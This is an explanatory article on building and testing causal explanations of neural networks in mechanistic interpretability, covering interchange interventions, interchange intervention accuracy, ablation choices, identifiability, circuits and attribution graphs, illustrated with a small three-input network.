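# Building causal models of how a neural network works when the variables and parameters are uncertain

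## Networks as causal models, and where the uncertainty lies

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes internally, in terms a person can follow. Each layer of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed quantities called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function (often replacing negative values with zero), and passes the output to the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs on a large set of examples, but it doesn't label what the activations represent. So researchers often propose a small causal model of the network, with a few meaningful variables, and then check whether the network responds to tampering as the model predicts.

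"Causal model" here means a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and rules for computing them from their causes. It predicts what happens when someone forces a variable to a value. Variables that get their values from outside the system are called exogenous, and those the rules compute are called endogenous.

A trained network already fits that definition. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) spells out the correspondence for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks. The inputs are the exogenous variables, each neuron's activation is an endogenous variable, and the weights, the biases (constants added at each neuron) and the activation function fix the rules. The full definition also needs a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) supplies one by pairing the network with a distribution of inputs,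 such as arithmetic prompts or images from one domain, that represents the behaviour under study. Changing this distribution changes the causal model even if the weights stay the same, so an explanation that holds on arithmetic prompts may not hold on other inputs.

All the randomness comes from the inputs. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes a small network as H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where X is the random input, and points out that the input and the intervention together determine every activation.

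A very small network will serve as the example from here on. It has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, one internal activation h and one output y:

h = max(0, a + b − 1)

y = max(0, h + c − 1)

The network's causal model has four arrows, from a and b to h and from h and c to y. The output y is 1 when the inputs a, b and c are all 1, and 0 otherwise.

### Why the network is not its own explanation

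Those two equations are a good explanation of a network with three inputs, but a complete list of equations for a network with billions of weights would be almost useless, though just as true. Researchers at Stanford AI Lab find it somewhat paradoxical that anyone can trace a deep learning model's operations one by one, since it is a closed, deterministic system, yet doing so does not answer the questions that made people want an explanation, such as whether the model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) likewise observe that the low-level causal facts are all known but opaque.

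Intervening on more neurons one at a time does not help. Setting one neuron to a new value shows a causal link to every neuron downstream of it, so, as *The Tangled Web They Weave* notes, repeating this for each neuron reproduces the network's architecture, which the experimenter already had. People can also hold very little of that architecture in their heads. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting components.

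Researchers therefore propose a high-level model, a small causal model with interpretable variables, as an explanation of the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a causal graph much smaller than the network's own computation graph. But being small isn't enough. Geiger and colleagues point out that a two-variable model, in which input causes output, can represent any behaviour. Such a model describes nothing inside the network. A useful explanation has to be more detailed than this two-variable model but simpler than the full computation graph.

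Since the hypothesis and the network are both causal models, an analyst can apply the same intervention to each and compare the results. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama language model handles cyclic concepts, sets up its problem this way.

### Two explanations that fit equally well

Here are two high-level models of the three-input network. Model 1 computes a AND b, then combines the result with c. Model 2 computes b AND c, then combines the result with a. The table shows the results of running the network and both models on every possible input.

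| a, b, c | h | y | a AND b | Model 1 output | b AND c | Model 2 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both models match y in all eight rows, which cover every possible input, so we cannot tell them apart by comparing their outputs alone.

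(Anyone can look at the equation for h and see that model 1 has it right. That is what makes the example useful, because there is a known answer to check the methods against. In a large network nobody can read the answer off the weights, and the choice has to come from experiments on the inside.)

The basic experiment is an intervention, which replaces the rule for one or more variables and leaves the other rules alone. A hard intervention replaces the rule with a constant, so that h stays at 1, for example, whatever a and b are. A soft intervention replaces it with a different function.

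An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to an average or to a value from another input. The choice of value can change the result, even in a network this small. Setting h to zero makes y 0 on all eight inputs, but setting h to its average over those inputs, 0.25, makes y 0.25 whenever c is 1.

Zeroing h does not separate the two models either. Forcing a AND b to false in model 1, or b AND c to false in model 2, makes the output 0 on every input, exactly as in the ablated network. Geiger and colleagues make the general point that an ablation study is meant to show whether a network uses something and leaves open how the network uses it.

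An interchange intervention is more discriminating. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, while setting a chosen internal part to the value it takes on another input, the source. (Many papers call this activation patching.) Take (0, 1, 1) as the base and (1, 1, 0) as the source:

1. On the source, h = max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1.
2. On the base, left alone, h = max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0 and y = max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0.
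3. On the base again, with h held at 1, y = max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1.

The output flips from 0 to 1, although the source input on its own also gives 0. The same swap in model 1 carries over the value of a AND b, which is true on the source. Because c is 1 on the base, the model's output becomes 1, matching the network. In model 2, b AND c is false on the source and a is 0 on the base, so the model incorrectly predicts 0.

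The swap puts the network into a state that no input produces, with a = 0 and h = 1, which is why it works where eight ordinary runs could not.

The procedure also works for variables with more than two values. The Stanford AI Lab researchers apply it to a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that the network first sums the first two. The base input 1, 3, 5 gives 9, with a partial sum of 4. The source input 4, 5, 6 has a partial sum of 9. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the base run's partial sum with that 9 should give 9 + 5 = 14. If the network outputs 14 when the experimenter replaces the corresponding activation in the base run with the one from the source run, that is some evidence for the hypothesis.

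### Alignment, and a score for the match

The swaps above depended on treating h as a AND b when testing model 1, and as b AND c when testing model 2. Each of these choices is an alignment, a map that specifies which activations carry a high-level variable and which activation patterns stand for which of its values. In Geiger and colleagues' formal definition, each high-level variable has its own non-overlapping group of activations, and the leftover activations form a group that the explanation ignores.

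For model 1, the variable a AND b aligns with h, with 1 meaning true and 0 meaning false. For model 2, no map from h to b AND c exists. The inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) both give h = 1, but b AND c is false on the first and true on the second, so the same activation would have to stand for both values. Geiger and colleagues point out that in such a case the high-level model is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment. Aligning b AND c with a different internal activation isn't possible either, because h is the only activation between the inputs and the output.

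Real cases are seldom this clean, and researchers want a number. The usual one is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output is the one the high-level model predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it over all ordered pairs of inputs:

IIA = (pairs where network and model agree after the swap) ÷ (all base–source pairs)

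Eight inputs make 64 ordered pairs. Model 1 matches the network on all 64, for an IIA of 100%, and Model 2 matches it on 52, for an IIA of 81.25%.

Model 2 has the mechanism wrong but still scores 81.25%. A model that always answers 0 would score higher, at 87.5%, because the network outputs 0 in 56 of the 64 cases after a swap. An IIA below 100% therefore means little without the score of a trivial baseline on the same swaps.

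A network can also get every input right and still have an imperfect IIA with the algorithm people would naturally attribute to it. Geiger and colleagues' 2022 paper gives the example of a two-input AND network with two hidden units. Each unit weights one input heavily and the other slightly (0.45 and 0.05 in one unit, 0.5 and 0.05 in the other). The network gets all four inputs right, but it differs from the textbook AND model on 6 of its 32 swaps, which happens to give an IIA of 81.25% again. One training step on the swaps changed the weights slightly (0.45 became 0.5012) and raised the IIA to 100%, while the outputs on the four ordinary inputs stayed the same.

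Some explanations, such as circuits, don't use a high-level model. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. Researchers usually test this claim by ablating everything outside the subgraph and checking whether the behaviour remains. Asiaee distinguishes the claim that certain components support a behaviour from the claim that a simpler causal object mirrors the network. In the three-input example, the circuit is the entire network, because replacing the signal along any one of the four arrows with zero stops the input (1, 1, 1) from giving 1. This identifies the parts of the circuit but doesn't establish what h means.

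### What the analyst does not know

The network's weights are known exactly. In the example every weight is 1 and both biases are −1, and even in a large network the analyst can print out every weight. An epidemiologist fitting a causal model, by contrast, is usually trying to estimate something about the world that nobody can look up. The interpretability researcher can inspect the whole system, so all the uncertainty is in the explanation, where it enters at three places.

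One source of uncertainty is the form of the model. Two AND gates in a row is a natural form for the example, but a counter that checks whether the inputs add up to three also matches all eight input–output pairs, and a decision tree would too. The network's equations do not determine which of these a person should use.

The choice of variables is also uncertain. Models 1 and 2 have the same form but differ over whether a AND b or b AND c is a variable. The choice is harder when the right variable is not any single activation. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a two-input AND network whose two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both inputs. The network outputs "true" when the sum of the two units, less 1.8, is above zero, and it is right on all four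 inputs. Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source input is (1, 1), and the first hidden unit's value in the base is replaced with its value in the source. The AND model predicts "true", but the network computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is "false". Someone who treats single neurons as the variables will conclude that the AND model is wrong. If the rotation is undone before swapping, the new coordinates are the two inputs, and every swap gives the result the AND model predicts. The negative finding was an artefact of using the wrong coordinates, which could not be detected from the failed swap alone.

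The last place uncertainty lies is in the parameters of the explanation, the quantities fitted when building it (effect sizes, cut-offs, alignment maps). The 20-degree angle in the rotated network is one of these, once the analyst has decided that rotations are worth trying. In the three-input network, the analyst has to choose a cut-off, the level of h above which a AND b counts as true. On the eight inputs h is always 0 or 1, so cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 do equally well. But if the analyst sets h to 0.5 by hand, with c at 1, the network outputs 0.5, and model 1 gives no prediction until someone picks a cut-off.

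These uncertainties are not independent. A failed swap might result from a wrong form, a wrong variable or a badly fitted alignment map, and it looks the same in each case, so the cause is hard to identify in practice.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and, using a standard analysis, found brain regions that appeared to predict emotion. The paper argues that interpretability produces similar artefacts, and that people tend to call them all "fragility" when they are four different problems with different remedies.

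Estimation error is the familiar kind of uncertainty, where the result depends on which data, random seed or settings the analyst used, or on a failure to correct for running many tests at once. Nobody can run every swap on a large network, so published IIA figures come from a sample of pairs, often with no margin of error. If an analyst tests model 2, which is wrong, on ten base–source pairs drawn at random from the 64, its predictions will match the network on all ten about one time in eight, and it will appear to have a perfect score.

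More data fixes that, but it doesn't fix misspecification, where even the best explanation of the permitted form fits the network poorly. Suppose the analyst requires the output of the three-input network to be a weighted sum of a, b and c plus a constant. The best such sum, by least squares over the eight inputs, is (a + b + c − 1)/4. On the input (1, 1, 1) it gives 1/2, while the network gives 1. More careful fitting can't remove this error, because it comes from the form itself. The remedy is to report the remaining error, so that readers can judge whether the form was adequate.

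Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well, and all of them may fit perfectly. An analyst who looks only at inputs and outputs cannot tell Models 1 and 2 apart, because both fit all eight cases exactly and there is no sampling error left to reduce. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems. Intervening on the network's internals does not always settle which explanation is right. A network may contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same output (overdetermination), and a circuit that contains only one of them can then pass an ablation test.

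The remaining failure is a mismatch between what was measured and what is claimed. The paper's example is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept off a network's activations. A researcher finds that the probe succeeds and reports that the network computes the concept. In the three-input network, a rule that checks whether b + c exceeds 1.5 recovers b AND c from the input values with 100% accuracy, even though the network never computes b AND c. The measurement is sound, but it shows only that the information is available in the inputs. A probe on a network with random weights can succeed for the same reason.

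## Stating what the model must answer

Whether an explanation of a network is any good depends on what people want it to predict. In the three-input example, Model 2 was right on every ordinary input and failed only on some of the swaps. So the first step is to fix the questions and the scoring. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* breaks this into four choices:

- the behaviour to explain, given as a distribution of inputs
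- the queries, which are questions about the network, with or without an intervention, and the weight each one gets
- the class of admissible explanations, such as circuits, decision trees or small causal models
- the measure of error, which gives the distance between an answer and the truth

For the three-input network, the behaviour could cover all eight inputs, each equally likely. Two example queries are "What is y on (1, 1, 0)?" and "What is y on (1, 1, 0) with h held at 0?"

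### One formula for the error

Once the analyst has made these choices, every admissible explanation e has an average error:

L(e) = E over queries q of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)

E is the average over the queries, using the chosen weights, and D measures the error. The analyst gets the true answer by running the network, applying the intervention if the query includes one. If the 64 swaps of h from the previous section have equal weight, and D is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, then Model 1 (a AND b first) has L = 0 and Model 2 (b AND c first) has L = 12/64 = 0.1875.

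The residual error is the smallest L that any explanation in the class achieves. It measures misspecification, and it depends on D. For the weighted sums in the previous section, where the best fit was (a + b + c − 1)/4, the residual error is 1/16 if D is the mean squared error over the eight inputs. If the analyst only cares whether the output is on or off, and counts any sum above 0.4 as on, the same weighted sum is right on all eight inputs and the residual error is zero. Either measure can be appropriate, depending on what the analyst wants from the explanation.

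A task is identifiable if only one explanation in the class reaches the smallest L, apart from differences the analyst has declared irrelevant (such as storing "true" as 0 instead of 1). Identifiability depends on both the task and the network. If several explanations tie, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of whichever one the search returned.

### Familiar scores as special cases

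Three common scores in interpretability turn out to be this formula with different choices filled in.

| Score | Queries | Admissible explanations | Measure of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | What is the concept's value, given the activations on an ordinary run? | Linear maps from activations to the concept | Share of wrong classifications |
| Circuit faithfulness | What does the network output when everything outside the candidate circuit is ablated? | Subgraphs of the network | KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are |
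| IIA | What does the network output after an interchange intervention, with all swaps weighted equally? | Alignments between a high-level model and the activations | 0 for a match, 1 for a mismatch |

IIA equals 1 − L, so Model 2's error of 0.1875 corresponds to an IIA of 81.25%. A probe's queries include no interventions, so even a perfectly accurate probe does not test how the network uses the information.

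Scores with the same name can also differ. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures faithfulness by setting everything outside the circuit to its average activation and computing

faithfulness = (circuit's mean score − mean score with everything ablated) ÷ (full network's mean score − mean score with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit gets 1. The paper also wants completeness, the same ratio with the circuit itself ablated, to be 0.

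Because this formula compares averages, errors on different inputs can cancel. In the three-input network, suppose y is the score and a circuit leaves out the input a, replacing it with its average of 0.5. The circuit outputs 0.5 on both (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), where the network outputs 0 and 1 respectively. It matches the network on every other input. Its mean output is 0.125, the same as the network's, and the mean with everything ablated is 0, so its faithfulness is exactly 1. Its completeness is 0, which is also a perfect score, even though the circuit ignores one of the three inputs. Comparing the outputs input by input would have revealed the errors.

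### Adding and removing queries

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that if some admissible explanation answers every query exactly, removing queries either enlarges the set of perfect explanations or leaves it unchanged. An explanation that answers all the original queries exactly also answers the remaining ones exactly, so every perfect explanation stays perfect, and others may become perfect.

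The three-input network shows this happening. Add a Model 3, which computes a AND c and then combines the result with b, and compare the three models on different lists of queries:

| Queries | Perfect explanations |
|---|---|
| All 64 swaps of h | Model 1 |
| The 8 unmodified inputs | Models 1, 2 and 3 |
| The 8 unmodified inputs, and the same 8 with h set to zero | Models 1, 2 and 3 |
| The 8 unmodified inputs, and one swap, from source (1, 1, 0) into base (0, 1, 1) | Model 1 |

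Restricting the queries to unmodified inputs lets both wrong models back in. Doubling the list with ablations doesn't remove them, while a single well-chosen swap does. (How to find such a query when nobody knows the answer is a separate problem.)

The weights affect how easy it is to notice an imperfect explanation, but not which explanations are perfect, as long as every query has some weight. If unmodified inputs make up 99% of the queries and swaps the remaining 1%, Model 2's error falls from 0.1875 to about 0.0019, and an analyst who samples a few hundred queries may well see no mistakes.

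The condition about a perfect explanation matters too. If two explanations each get one query wrong, but not the same one, they are tied, and dropping either of those queries breaks the tie. So when every candidate is imperfect, as is usual with large networks, removing queries can leave a single best explanation.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The kind of query also limits what an analyst can conclude. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme, which distinguishes associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals (what would have happened in one particular case). Each kind needs stronger evidence than the one before it.

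Their running example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the two are associated, but the layer may not compute refusal. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, intervening on them affects refusal on the prompts tested. The layer still may not be *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not hold on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). A counterfactual claim is about a single prompt, for example, that the model complied with it but would have refused had the activations been different.

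In the three-input network, y is 1 only when h is 1, which is an association. Holding h at 1 on all eight inputs raises the average of y from 0.125 to 0.5, which is the effect of an intervention. On the input (0, 1, 1), y would have been 1 if h had been 1, which is a counterfactual. The average effect doesn't determine the effect on each input. On (0, 1, 0), for example, holding h at 1 doesn't change y, because c is 0.

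Joshi and colleagues argue that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Pearl's method computes a counterfactual in three steps: infer the hidden factors that produced the observed run, make the change, then recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say activation patching carries out only the second step.

For a question about a particular activation, this seems too strict. In medicine, say, the hidden factors are facts about a patient that a doctor can't observe or hold fixed while trying a different drug. A deterministic network, which *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes as a complete causal graph, has no such factors, so anyone can run the same input again with h set to 1 and read off the answer. (If a language model picks its words at random, the experimenter has to reuse the random seed as well.)

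The argument is much stronger for counterfactuals about concepts, such as "would the model have complied if it had taken the request for a joke?" No activation is labelled "takes this for a joke", so the answer depends on which activations the alignment matches to that concept, and on what else about the request stays the same. Joshi and colleagues point out that testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires cases where one changes and the other doesn't. Someone has to supply those cases, even with full access to the activations.

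The paper classes interchange interventions as interventional evidence in the coding guide for its pilot study, but as counterfactual evidence in its checklist for practitioners. "Counterfactual" seems right for a single swap on a known input if the claim is about the activation. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) averages over many swaps, so it supports a claim about a population of inputs.

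For the pilot study, language models, with some human checking, annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and classified 53.5% as using wording that could suggest more than the method supports. That figure is shaky, because when seven language models classified the same claims under identical instructions, their rates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. It also depends partly on the verb "encodes", which counts as the strongest kind of claim in the coding guide but only as an association in the checklist.

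Pearl's scheme doesn't address the difference between whether a network uses a component and how it uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that this difference matters for patching as well as ablation. An intervention may not even show that the component matters in normal operation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) gives an example in which a patch changes the output through a pathway that the unmodified network doesn't use.

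A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer has three activations, (x, 0, x), where x is the input, and the output is the sum of the last two. The first activation does not affect the output. The second would, but it is always 0 in ordinary runs. A researcher patches along the direction (1, 1, 0), with x = 0 in the base and x = 1 in the source. The patched activations are (½, ½, 0), and the output rises from 0 to ½. The direction tracks x and patching it changes the output, yet in ordinary runs the output depends on x only through the third activation, which the patch did not change.

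### Ablation values and contrasting inputs

A query that involves an ablation must specify the replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several options: zero, an average (mean ablation), a value from another input (resample ablation), the constant that least damages the network's performance (optimal ablation), and adding random noise to the input. The paper points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the network.

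Replacing an activation with its mean gives later layers a typical value that carries no information about the current input, while resampling gives them specific information about some other input. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) relies on mean ablation but acknowledges the objections to it: the mean may be a value that never occurs in the network, it can affect performance unpredictably, and it removes variation that the network might depend on. A stricter test would require that an "irrelevant" activation can take any value it has on the pretraining data without affecting the result. In early experiments, the researchers found this requirement much harder to satisfy.

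Resampling also requires a contrasting input, and this choice can matter even more. Suppose an analyst is testing whether h matters on (1, 1, 1), where the three-input network outputs 1. Patching in the value of h from (0, 1, 1), which is 0, changes the output to 0. Patching in the value from (1, 1, 0), which is 1, changes nothing. This second contrast differs from the original input only in c, so the experiment shows that h carries no information about c, not that h is irrelevant.

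For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a contrasting input that removes the relevant information and keeps the rest of the prompt as similar as possible. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, says that the contrasting input "defines the task to a large extent", and fixes in advance which contrasting input goes with each example. For a multiple-choice question, the contrasting input might use different answer symbols or list the answers in a different order.

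The direction of the patch also matters. For example, the input (1, 1, 1) and the contrast (0, 1, 0) differ in both a and c. Copying h from the contrast into (1, 1, 1) changes the output from 1 to 0, so on this pair the output depends on h. Copying h from (1, 1, 1) into the contrast leaves the output at 0 because c is still 0, so restoring h isn't enough to restore the output of 1. Both results are correct, but an analyst who ran only one experiment could conclude from the first that h is essential, or from the second that it is useless.

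Hu and colleagues cite Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) for the finding that patching results can vary with the metric and with how the experimenter corrupts the input. More recent papers try to measure this dependence. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), for example, reports that one method of ranking components in GPT-2 small scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps a chosen set of components fixed and compares removal with patching in two directions, without assuming that one circuit is correct for every kind of ablation.

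### Choosing a task that flatters the explanation

One obvious objection to this freedom is that an analyst who picks the queries, the admissible explanations and the measure of error can pick them so that a favourite explanation comes out best.

A task can easily be identifiable in the formal sense and still select a wrong model. Someone who likes Model 2 could test it only on the eight unmodified inputs and the eight ablated ones, where it makes no mistakes, and allow only one other explanation, "the output is always 0". Model 2 would then be the unique winner, even though it is wrong.

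*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that its framework doesn't prevent this. It replies that no choice of task is correct regardless of purpose, and that the analyst must declare the choice. Readers can then see that the list of candidates was short and treat this as an assumption instead of a finding. Analysts already make these choices whenever they pick a method, usually without saying so. The paper adds that narrowing the queries cannot make a task identifiable, because of the result about perfect explanations.

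That last point offers protection only when a perfect explanation is available. If the candidates are Models 2 and 3, without Model 1, each gets 12 of the 64 swaps wrong, so they tie. Removing the swap from source (1, 1, 1) into base (0, 1, 1) makes Model 2 win, with 11 errors to Model 3's 12. Declaring the list of swaps would reveal the omission only if someone asked why it had 63 swaps instead of 64.

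Declaring the task is still useful because a reader with the same network can rerun the comparison with Model 1 added or the missing swap restored. It is more useful if the analyst fixes the task before seeing any results, as preregistration requires in psychology. Exploratory work can't do this because it begins without a hypothesis to test, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work from the framework.

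## Choosing the form of the model

A modeling task has to specify which kinds of explanation are allowed, and for trained networks researchers mostly choose from four. A circuit keeps some of the network's existing components and discards the rest. An attribution graph traces one output back through a replacement network of learned features. A high-level algorithm uses meaningful variables that researchers propose and then match to the network's activations. A weight decomposition splits the network's weights into simpler pieces. All four are causal models, but they have different variables and fail in different ways.

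Most of the examples below are transformers, the usual design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a vector of activations, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. Every layer reads the residual stream and adds its output back to the stream. At the end, the network gives each possible next token a score, called a logit.

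### Circuits of existing components

The variables in a circuit are the outputs of parts the network already has, such as neurons, MLP layers or attention heads (the units that work side by side within an attention layer). The mechanisms are the network's own computations, so the analyst only has to estimate which parts and connections to keep. The usual steps are:

1. Choose the prompts, the contrasting inputs and a metric, such as the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers.
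2. Patch or ablate one connection at a time, and drop those that barely affect the metric.
3. Ablate everything dropped, all at once, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.
4. Work out what each remaining part does.

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for the subgraph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, points out that patching takes a lot of compute because every step requires running the network. A four-layer transformer with six heads per layer has 24 heads and 4 MLP layers, and 318 possible connections between them. Testing each connection on 1,000 prompts takes 318,000 runs. Attribution patching takes less compute because it estimates the effects from gradients, but the estimates are approximate.

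None of this automates step 4. A circuit can show that a head matters without showing what it computes, and a head or MLP layer may do many unrelated things on other inputs. The error appears as a gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full network's, and the size of that gap depends on the ablation method.

### Attribution graphs on a replacement network

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, possibly because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers using features that are mostly inactive on any given token. If x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, the transcoder computes

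a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l)

Here a(l) holds the activations of the layer's features, ŷ(l) is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output, and E and D are learned matrices. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others alone. Training penalises both the error in ŷ and the number and strength of active features. (A sparse autoencoder, by comparison, rewrites the activations at one point in the network without replacing any computation.)

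"Cross-layer" means that a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but its causal structure is wrong if the network actually passes the concept through seven layers.

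Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder's output gives the replacement network. The largest one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features. Its top prediction matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts, which the researchers had limited to those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. That is too inaccurate to explain individual outputs, so they correct the replacement network separately for each prompt:

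- They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each of the others, at their values in the original run. They do the same with the normalisation factors that rescale activations.
- They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

The corrected network's activations and outputs match the original's exactly on that prompt. Freezing also makes the direct effects between features linear. The edge from one feature to another is the source's activation times a fixed weight, and the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. The researchers then prune the graph, typically removing about 90% of the nodes while losing 20% of the explained behaviour. They also group related features by hand.

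The exact match on the original input is weak evidence about the mechanism, because the error nodes guarantee that match. Suppose a transcoder for the three-input network learns a feature equal to only 0.9h. On (1, 1, 1) the feature is 0.9, the error node adds 0.1, and y is correctly 1. If we then change a to 0, h and y both drop to 0 in the real network. In the corrected replacement, the feature also drops to 0, but the error node still adds 0.1, so y is 0.1 and no longer matches the real network.

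Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by perturbing features in the original network. For the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, the graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, with the last digit of 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

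They also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The influence the graph assigned to one feature over another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect (1 would mean the same order). In another test, they perturbed the corrected replacement and the original in the same way. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

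These checks support the graphs as rough guides to a mechanism, but they give weaker support for individual edges, because the researchers usually perturbed several features at once and reported the layer range with the largest effect. They also kept attention frozen during the perturbations, which almost guarantees that a direct edge will appear correct. The experiments therefore really test whether the effect carries on to later features and the output.

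Freezing attention leaves out how the network computes its attention pattern. In one example, a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to that word. Graphs also omit inactive features by default. On the input (0, 1, 1), the three-input network outputs 0 because h is off, so a graph containing only active units would omit the reason for the output.

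Other omissions end up in the error nodes, which have no incoming edges and no interpretation. One measure of this loss is the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones. When a request for malware was disguised with odd spelling, error nodes made up almost all of the part of the graph for the disguised words, and the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal.

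Most of the computation goes into training the transcoders, before any graph is made. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 2 million features for a 2-billion-parameter model takes about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, and that training one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 3,844 hours. Analysts can skip this step if someone has already trained transcoders for their model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for popular open-weights models, and *circuit-tracer* computes the graphs from pre-trained transcoders. Reading the graphs still takes time, because even a pruned one often has hundreds of nodes.

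### High-level algorithms

An analyst can instead start from a guess about the network's algorithm. The variables are then whatever the analyst thinks the network might compute, and the mechanisms are ordinary functions of those variables.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, did this for a version of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, which they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They wrote down the states the network might pass through. It might still hold X, Y and Z separately, it might have added two of them, or it might have the full sum. Each possibility became a small causal model with one intermediate variable P. The model that adds X and Y first, for example, is

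P = X + Y

O = P + Z

They then searched each layer for a group of directions in activation space that behaves like P under interchange interventions, and scored each model by its IIA.

Up to layer 4, the models with separate numbers scored highly. At layer 11, only the full sum was left. Between those layers, the network changed gradually and none of the informative models fit well, although X + Y did better than the other two partial sums. The researchers think this is because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can use X but not Z when it processes Y.

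The full-sum model had perfect accuracy at every layer, including those where the network had not yet computed any sums. With 256 directions available, the search could always find some that carried all the information the output depended on. A model in which P is already the answer therefore passes every test without explaining how the network computes the answer, as does the two-variable model in which input causes output.

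This form leaves out how the network computes P from the inputs, and every activation that the alignment ignores. If the algorithm is wrong or incomplete, IIA will be below 100%. Testing one hypothesis on a small network takes little compute, but the amount rises with the number of hypotheses. The addition task took 216 searches to cover six models, 12 layers and three subspace sizes, and the researchers ran another 96 with smaller subspaces.

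### Decomposing the weights

Activations show what a network has computed on an input, and the weights determine how it computes them. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to split the weights into components so that the network uses only a few of them on each input.

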